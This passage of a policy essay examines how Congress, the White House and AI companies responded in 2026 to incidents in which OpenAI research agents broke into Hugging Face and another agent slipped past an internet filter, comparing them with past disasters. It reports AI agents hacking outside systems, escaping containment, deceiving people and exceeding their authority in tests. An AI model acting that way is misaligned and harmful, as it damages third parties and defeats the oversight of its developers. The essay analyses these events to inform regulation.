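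The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what step 4 requires. It would make the largest developers submit to independent audits and report safety incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. But a break-in that exposed five datasets probably wouldn't meet that standard, so even with this law in force, officials might not have had the power to stop OpenAI's tests in July. Trahan promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

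As introduced, the bill would also have removed some existing restraint. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not have responded to the next incident with a stricter audit law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban of this kind. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the debate that Keith attended.

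Of the bills on the list, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop development in advance. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public, and would forbid the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill include getting into secured computer systems without authorization, which the July agents did. The agents would not necessarily qualify, because the definition has other criteria, but Sanders and Casar evidently had in mind systems much closer to existing ones than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

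### Making developers pay

A liability law could restrain developers without telling them what they may train. Tan's model of an AI race implies that fear of a shared catastrophe won't slow the leader, but a penalty falling on the leader alone can. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would create such a penalty for hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators could be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage.

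This standard is meant to solve a problem with existing criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing what its agents could do, because it was measuring their hacking ability at the time. A jury would still have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable.

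Civil damages might be too small to deter large developers. The agents did little lasting harm to Hugging Face, and a large developer could cover the damages from many such break-ins with a few hours' revenue. The threat of prison, which Murphy emphasized, might worry executives more. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would have to pay even if it had not been careless. That would cover physical harm, but victims could claim only after they had suffered it.

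Companies can also try to pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract wouldn't normally bind an outside victim like Hugging Face. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for such third parties to sue developers.

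On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under existing law in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. It isn't asking for damages, but it wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If LASST won, a court could restrain OpenAI, though not other developers, without waiting for Congress. OpenAI could go on training the same models, but every escape would put it in breach of a court order, which would give it a strong reason to improve its containment.

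### How senators and the president read the warning

The Senate hearing on September 30 is the best evidence of how politicians understood the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, interpreted the incidents as step 3 requires. "These are our warning shots," he said. He told the senators that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and he asked for independent evaluations throughout development, including while companies use models internally.

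Hawley, who chaired the hearing, took a simpler view. He compared AI agents to any other faulty product and said that the people who make them should pay for the damage. This view has a practical advantage, since a senator can support a liability law without an opinion on misalignment or the agents' goals. But unlike most faulty products, AI agents may become more dangerous as they learn to hide their faults. If Congress thought of them only as products, it might prepare for more damage of the same kind and miss the argument that later systems could be much harder to stop.

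The main objection to slowing AI development was competition with China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Even if he is right, a country can control the agents it deploys and still race to develop better ones. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

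President Trump preferred a pledge, and the day before the hearing he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for companies to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that, the same day, the president ruled out measures that would slow the technology.

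The accord could still be useful because an auditor who finds a serious fault creates a record of it, and a company that ignored the fault would look worse in court if Congress later passed a liability law. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the two governments would hold another exchange by November. The channel places no limit on either country, but it might help. In the mathematical models of a race described earlier, each side is more likely to hold back if it can see what the other is doing, and a shared account of incidents would be a small step toward that.

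### What the companies did

The companies acted faster than Congress. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped its external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

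These pauses restrained training, which nothing in Congress had yet done, but they were short and partial. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause. It covered training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, and the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

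Three days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. This is the clearest success for the optimists in the record. If the report is accurate, OpenAI recognized the behavior as misalignment and gave up a product because of it, which makes steps 3 and 4 look plausible inside a laboratory. But OpenAI made the decision alone and could reverse it alone. AISI's tests of a model called GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that development of the series continued.

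Anthropic's record shows that a voluntary commitment is a weak guide to what a company will do. In February 2026, it removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the end of August, it had paused some training anyway. It dropped the promise when keeping it seemed too great a disadvantage, then did part of what it had promised when the danger seemed greater. The state of the competition would help an outsider predict its next decision more than its written policy would.

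Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to recognize this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. If evaluators were free to publish their findings, they could tell each company whether its rivals were also being careful, though they do not slow anything down by themselves.

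AI companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle as well as a commercial one, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. An exemption might let them coordinate, but Hawley, one of the few Republicans calling for binding rules, told the hearing that he opposed any exemption for AI companies and didn't want them "colluding any further". His suspicion is understandable, since an agreement among the leading developers could also protect them from smaller rivals. A rule imposed by Congress would avoid the problem because companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

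### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. By the end of the month, members of both parties had set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with Moran as one of its three chairs. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to investigate quickly when a system malfunctions. Congress had no such group in July to explain to members what the agents had done, so members may understand the next incident better.

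Trahan also began to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Politico reported that she would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues add that her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The bill could therefore lose some of its bipartisan support as it becomes more demanding.

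The measures that advanced furthest that autumn dealt with related problems. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the electricity costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 local or state ballot measures to restrict data centres. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House also supported tighter limits on AI chip sales to China, after a scandal about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive led to criticism of how the administration had policed those sales. All of these measures could slow some AI developers, because training requires chips and electricity. But people supported them for reasons largely unrelated to misaligned agents, and the chip limits would apply to a rival country rather than to the companies whose agents had escaped.

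This gives some support to the view in *Warning shots a theory* that restraint may come from other grievances. It gives weaker support to the five steps, because a town can refuse a data centre over its electricity bills without a warning shot, and the developer may build somewhere else.

### Was this a strong response?

Optimists can point to how quickly governments and companies responded. Two bipartisan bills appeared within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and within ten weeks the company had twice paused training and reportedly withheld a model. Ordinary people saw hardly any of the harm, so a more serious incident might prompt a much stronger response. Proposals also became stronger over time, from a bill that would apply only after an incident to a proposal to halt advanced development. The chance that an incident leads to adequate restraint, as used in the earlier calculation, may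 be rising.

Pessimists can reply that the companies paused voluntarily and that Congress had passed none of the bills that would restrain developers. They can also cite Clement Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, who told the public that the answer was "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Reason reports. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to consider proposals for government and industry to deploy defensive AI together. More use of AI in defence would give developers more customers and a patriotic argument for moving fast.

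The pessimists are right about the record so far, but the argument about defence can be taken too far. A company attacked at machine speed has good reason to defend itself with AI, and better defences would stop misaligned agents as well as criminals. Congress can also both pay for defence and limit training. The danger is that if defensive AI works, fewer break-ins will succeed, and politicians may lose interest while the models' aims stay the same. This is Christiano's old doubt about medium-sized warnings, and defence spending would make it more pressing.

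The lack of a law after four months is, by itself, only weak evidence that Congress will never respond. Suppose that a Congress that will eventually respond has a 15% chance of passing a law in that time, and that one that never will has no chance. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should lower the chance of an eventual response only from 50% to about 46%. The figures are illustrative, but any realistic estimate for so short a period would give a similarly small change. The July attack and the escapes of the following weeks were also not independent tests, because the same Congress and president faced all of them, with many of the same bills.

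The record of one country is still informative here because the companies involved in these incidents were American, and a foreign law could not easily have replaced an American one. But the United States had unusual politics in 2026, with a president hostile to regulation in office and an election a few months away. A different government might have responded to the same attack with an emergency law, or might not have signed even a voluntary accord.

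Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu said in August 2026 that his bill needed to pass that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without those votes, any binding federal law before January 2029 will need Trump's signature. His June order on vetting models suggests that he might sign a bill presented as a national security measure, but probably not one presented as a way to slow AI down.

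## How earlier disasters and near misses changed policy

Four months without a new law is not unusual after a disaster. Researchers often cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989 as an accident that led to a law, yet Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. Earlier cases give a rough idea of how often disasters and near misses lead to binding rules, how long the rules take, and whether they address what went wrong.

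### How an event gets onto the agenda

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 as part of a theory about why governments take up some problems and ignore others. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon described three mostly separate streams of activity: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics. Politics here means who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is. A "window" for change opens when somebody connects a problem to a ready policy while the politics are favourable. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but change still requires a workable policy and enough political support to pass it.

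Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad, since it could cover a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience as well as a disaster. His own definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. That harm must be concentrated in one area or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

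The attack on Hugging Face fits most of this definition, and near misses can fit it too. But the companies involved knew about the attack before the public or Congress did. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event, and a developer that learns of an incident first has time to prepare its own account of it.

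Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill did visible damage, and public anger ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. Misaligned agents that copy files from a server are closer to Three Mile Island because their effects are also hard to see, although opinion on AI has not yet split as neatly along party lines.

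Many disasters don't change policy. One reason is what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as control over both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that deal with it. Policy can stay the same for decades until the monopoly breaks down. If people keep defining the escape of an AI agent as a computer security problem, security specialists will keep handling it, and they have no power over what developers train.

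DeLeo and colleagues also cite research showing that a single event seldom opens a policy window. Windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring places. This supports the more hopeful assumption in the earlier calculation, that each alarming incident makes adequate restraint a little more likely than the last one did. But a window stays open only while the public and the press are still thinking about the disaster.

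### Attention is easier to get than a law

*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states that had a mass shooting with states that did not, using bills and laws from 1989 to 2014. A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in that state's legislature over the following year. Although they accounted for only about 0.13% of gun deaths in the period, each death in a mass shooting had roughly 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide.

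Mass shootings led to many proposals everywhere, but the laws that followed depended on what the people in power already wanted. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The study found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in control.

If legislators respond to AI harms in the same way, one dramatic attack by AI agents could affect legislation more than thousands of separate frauds that cost more in total. But the attack could also lead to laws that help developers move faster. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun control supporters had since become better organized, which gave the cause well-informed champions ready to promote specific policies whenever the issue made the news. Opponents had organized too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20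 states had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

DeLeo and colleagues measured congressional attention to disease outbreaks by counting mentions of COVID-19, Ebola, SARS and two kinds of influenza in the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members say on the floor. They counted mentions in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020 and estimated how the count changed with the number of cases worldwide. An increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, had a coefficient of 0.706. They interpret this as almost 70% more mentions, but coefficients in this type of model are logarithms, so it should mean that mentions roughly doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2.03). For avian influenza, about eight more human cases went with roughly a third more mentions, so Congress can evidently become alarmed about a danger that has hurt very few people.

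Congress also responded quickly to COVID-19, with eleven laws taking effect between March and August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, went from introduction to the president's signature in two days. The laws paid for tests, treatment, sick leave and economic relief. None of them changed existing policies or institutions to prevent another pandemic. This is not surprising in the middle of an emergency, but it shows that a fast and expensive response can leave the cause unaddressed. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, because many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

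### Risky virus research after COVID-19

The best-known historical argument against relying on AI warning shots concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this partly to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In 2022, Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argued that COVID-19 had given governments every reason to stop the riskiest of these experiments, whether or not one had caused the pandemic, and that they had done almost nothing.

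Soares saw this as an easy practice run for AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Few scientists wanted to do the experiments, and governments often paid for them, so no large industry would have fought a ban. AI has enormous commercial support, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He thought that if governments could not manage the easier task after a pandemic, nobody should expect them to manage the harder one after an AI incident.

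He had some sympathy with the hope that people worried about such risks would become more senior and so have more influence next time, but he wanted its supporters to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021. The test may also have been less decisive than he claimed. He wrote of a valiant effort to change policy without describing any particular campaign, and a government's failure to adopt a measure is weaker evidence if few people pressed for it.

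If Anyone Builds It, in a fuller version from August 2025, adds that biosecurity experts had warned about lax laboratories before the pandemic, and that dangerous pathogens had leaked fairly regularly despite existing rules. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest research. They said this research continued "largely unfettered" worldwide, and that the issue had become so political that reform might now be harder. They acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research.

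In 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that would have tightened oversight of gain-of-function research. Its starting date was May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Officials missed the deadline. They also missed a November 2025 deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

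The replacement came on July 20, 2026, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such experiments, thinks the ban covers the revival of the 1918 influenza virus and work like that of the scientists who adapted bird flu to infect new hosts (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

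The ban has large gaps. Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get federal money if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the prohibited category. Scientists make the first judgement about their own proposals, although the panel may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. A scientist who fails to recognize and report unexpected dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would need a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (May 2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. On November 17, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still reported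 a need for further legislation.

Some scientists think even the partial ban goes too far. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the definitions are broad enough to hamper work on future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. If he is right, a government responding to a warning can restrict useful defensive research along with the dangerous kind. A badly drafted limit on AI testing could also restrict useful defensive research.

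Soares's claim that governments had done approximately nothing is therefore out of date for the United States. Conditions on federal grants are enforceable, so they count as a partial form of binding restraint. But the ban came more than six years after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. If restraint on AI took that long, the earlier calculation would give a zero chance of success even with a five-year interval.

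AI also looks harder to restrict than virus research, which the government could limit without asking Congress because it funded much of the work. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so withdrawing federal grants would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic. A binding limit on their training would probably require a statute, and even opponents of gain-of-function research have not obtained one for that field.

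### Dangerous things that governments did restrict

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to So8res that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. He called this the only viable counterargument he had heard. COVID-19 is one case, and he thought people should keep some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would act sensibly on advanced AI. He added that examples would make the argument more convincing, and suggested the effort to fix the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons.

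Other people in the discussion suggested chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as precedents. CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, 28 months later. This precedent is encouraging because the warning came from instruments rather than a disaster, when most of the harm was still in the future and ordinary people could not see the ozone hole.

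Kaj Sotala, another commenter, remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg summarizing his work on bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". As Sotala recalled it, Sandberg's examples were human cloning, chemical weapons (which are not very effective in modern war), and CFCs (which industry could replace with equally good alternatives). This second-hand recollection deserves less weight than a published study, but the claim fits those cases well.

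Low demand for a technology seems to make a ban easier, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Few people wanted gain-of-function research, yet restricting it took years. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many governments have had strong reasons to want them. Mau, a commenter, thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. This is the sort of inconsistency that Kokotajlo had in mind.

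The nuclear case also has limits as a model. LawrenceC pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and could put pressure on the countries they protected. Both kept their own weapons. The United States and China could reach a similar bargain on AI and still race each other, and the bargain would do little about misalignment if the most dangerous systems were their own. Mau hoped that a conspicuous AI warning would give both countries a strong reason to discourage risky development. They would then have to restrain themselves. That is closer to what the major powers did when they gave up chemical weapons and let inspectors verify that their stocks were destroyed, though by then those weapons were of little use to them against each other.

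Sandberg's rule suggests that a general ban on advanced AI would be hard to achieve, because companies, armies and ordinary customers all want the technology. Narrow restrictions have better prospects. No customer wants an agent that breaks into other people's computers, so a rule against releasing such agents would have few open opponents. But customers do want agents that persist with difficult tasks and work well together, and OpenAI had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do both. The CFC case suggests that developers would lose much less by giving up dangerous systems if researchers could build ones that were nearly as useful and demonstrably safer. Technical safety research could then make laws easier to pass as well as making the systems safer.

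### Five cases compared

The table gives the time from each event to the first important binding rule meant to prevent a repeat. For COVID-19 and Colonial Pipeline, the executive branch issued the rule, not Congress.

| Event | Harm | Time to a binding rule | Did the rule address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Measured damage to the ozone layer, with most of the harm still to come | 28 months to the signing of the Montreal Protocol | Yes, it limited the chemicals responsible |
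| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Severe and visible damage to the Alaskan coast | 17 months | Largely, by changing the rules on preventing and cleaning up spills |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 people killed | 10 weeks to a new aviation security law | Yes for hijacking, but the United States also invaded Iraq |
| COVID-19, declared a pandemic in 2020 | Millions of deaths | More than six years to the American funding ban | Unknown, because the origin of the virus is unsettled |
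| Colonial Pipeline attack, 2021 | Fuel shortages and a $4.4 million ransom | Three weeks to a federal security directive | Partly, by requiring pipeline operators to report attacks and later to improve their defences |

The size of the harm does not predict the speed of the response. COVID-19 killed far more people than all the other events together, but the preventive rule that followed it took the longest. The fastest rule came after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which killed nobody. The criminals had locked only the billing systems, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and the White House became involved within days.

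Hackers did more direct physical harm in Ukraine. In 2015, they cut off power to about 230,000 people for several hours by attacking three electricity distributors. The following year, they briefly shut down a substation near Kyiv in an attack apparently meant to do lasting damage. Security specialists studied both attacks closely, but few other people remember them. This favours the optimists, because it suggests that a digital attack can alarm the public without destroying anything if it interrupts ordinary life. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces, and American politicians take more notice of queues at American petrol stations than of blackouts abroad.

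The pipeline response was quick because the Transportation Security Administration could already issue binding orders to pipeline operators. The Commerce Department's brief export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were quick for a similar reason. Congress had spent years arguing over oil spill bills before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so it had proposals to return to. These examples support drafting AI laws in advance, and perhaps also giving an agency standing authority over training and release before an emergency. But the pipeline directives required potential victims to defend themselves better. A similar order after an AI attack would leave the developer free to train the same kind of agent again.

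### Finding the cause, or choosing the wrong one

The Apollo 1 fire led to a good technical response. It killed three astronauts in their capsule during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable combination of faults, which *If Anyone Builds It* describes. A door had rubbed the insulation off a silver-plated copper wire near a cooling pipe that tended to leak. The capsule was full of pure oxygen and contained flammable materials. The crew had to release the cabin pressure before they could open the hatch, but the controls for that were behind the fire. NASA redesigned the capsule, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded.

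NASA also waited more than 20 months before it flew another crew, although it was racing the Soviet Union and had a deadline at the end of the decade. This is some evidence that competition doesn't always prevent caution. But NASA had an unusually clear interest in stopping to fix the fault, which endangered both its astronauts and its chance of winning the race. An AI developer, by contrast, may be able to hide a fault with further training and go on selling the product.

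Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA learned from the fire because its engineers understood every component and already had a design that almost worked. AI developers train their systems instead of designing them part by part. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding exactly what caused it. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since investigators reconstructed much of what the July agents did and why. But they did not examine how training had produced such agents, which would be the equivalent of finding the worn wire. Lawmakers can require better containment without that explanation, but a law requiring developers to remove the fault cannot work until somebody knows what it is.

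After a disaster, people can also act against the wrong cause, as with the invasion of Iraq 18 months after September 11. In Kingdon's terms, the invasion was a policy that some officials already wanted, and the attacks were a problem they could connect it to. Gun legislation after mass shootings follows a similar pattern. An AI incident could therefore strengthen whichever group is best prepared, such as people who want to limit training more tightly, protect developers from state laws, or build military AI faster.

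### Warnings that left no record

All five cases in the table are famous, and people usually become interested in a warning because of what followed it. Warnings that everyone ignored, and that no later disaster made famous, are much less likely to be listed. This can make past governments look far more responsive than they were. If governments acted on 20 out of 100 warnings, and historians recorded 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 that governments ignored, governments would seem to have acted on 69% of warnings (18 of 26) instead of 20%.

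LawrenceC suspected an opposite bias, in which people overlook many sensible things that large governments have done, such as early environmental protection and social welfare programmes, because a danger that officials deal with in time soon stops being interesting. Writers can make governments look hopeless or capable depending on whether they choose COVID-19 or the ozone layer as their example.

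The gun study is less open to this problem because Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin started with the shootings and then looked for laws, so they also counted shootings that led to no new law. Its results are also less encouraging than most others in the table. Nobody could yet do the same for AI, because that would require a full list of incidents, including those that companies fixed and never made public.

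## Surveys and forecasts, and whether people get used to AI harm

Each incident in 2026 could have alarmed people or led them to accept such harms as normal. Pessimists expect people to get used to the incidents. If so, each one is less likely than the last to lead to adequate restraint, and a longer interval before physical danger hardly helps, as the earlier timing calculation showed.

### How people get used to a danger

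In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens inside an organization. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and seven astronauts died. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and every safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She stressed that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules.

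OpenAI's behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face looks similar, since its staff saw several warning signs and restarted the tests anyway. But the engineers Vaughan described knew about the damage and accepted it, whereas OpenAI says its managers hadn't understood what the agents' message board meant.

After the attack, the company became more sensitive to warning signs. In June, it had not stopped a test over a whole message board, but in September it paused most work in which its best models used tools after a single agent escaped past an internet filter. This kind of caution can fade. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, but its managers later accepted foam striking the spacecraft during launch, and in 2003 such a strike destroyed Columbia.

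In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". Specialists worry about a problem before anyone else does. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve it. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and who benefits from things as they are. Interest fades, and a newer problem replaces the old one.

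Downs thought the public was most likely to lose interest when a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others. AI fraud fits this description well, since most people are not victims in a given year and many find AI useful. But he also argued that agencies and programmes set up during the period of alarm often survive it, so a law passed quickly could outlast the public's attention.

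In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm becomes reasonable, it is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as foolish. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

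Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is the one that gave the effect its name. In science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a turning point, and only villains ignore it. Real chatbots began making such claims while imitating human writing, when there was little reason to believe them. Developers responded by training or instructing their models to treat the question as open. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think those models were conscious, but they worry that a better-founded claim from a later system would get the same response.

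They expect the same with escape and deception, partly because the harm may not grow in proportion to the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. A series of small, harmless failures could therefore be followed directly by a system that succeeds.

The July attack is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. AI models had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, so a bolder attempt should have drawn little reaction. Instead, it led to bills, a Senate hearing and pauses in training. The reaction may have been stronger because the attack had a real victim, so people could not dismiss it as an artificial test. They could still react less to the next attack on a company, which would lack that novelty. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can explain any strong reaction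 by saying that the alarm must not have come too early. A fair test would compare reactions to several incidents of the same type and of increasing severity.

### Fraud losses and incident counts

The largest official figures on AI-related harm are for fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its report for 2025 was the first in 25 years with a separate section on AI. SecureWorld (2026) reports that the centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the centre and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses.

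The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Criminals may use AI more in the kinds of fraud that already made the most money, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a given scam twice as profitable. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 71%. Investment scams are also the most expensive type of online crime without AI.

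The FBI warned that its AI figures might be too low. A victim who receives a well-written message usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and many victims never complain. Other errors inflate the figures, because a victim may blame AI for a fake video that a criminal made with ordinary editing software. The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, but nobody knows by how much.

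The FBI's AI total also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI had not published a separate one before. Total complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. If AI-related complaints rise in the next report, part of the increase may come from victims who have learned to mention AI. A large increase in losses from a well-defined type of fraud, such as fake video calls, would be better evidence.

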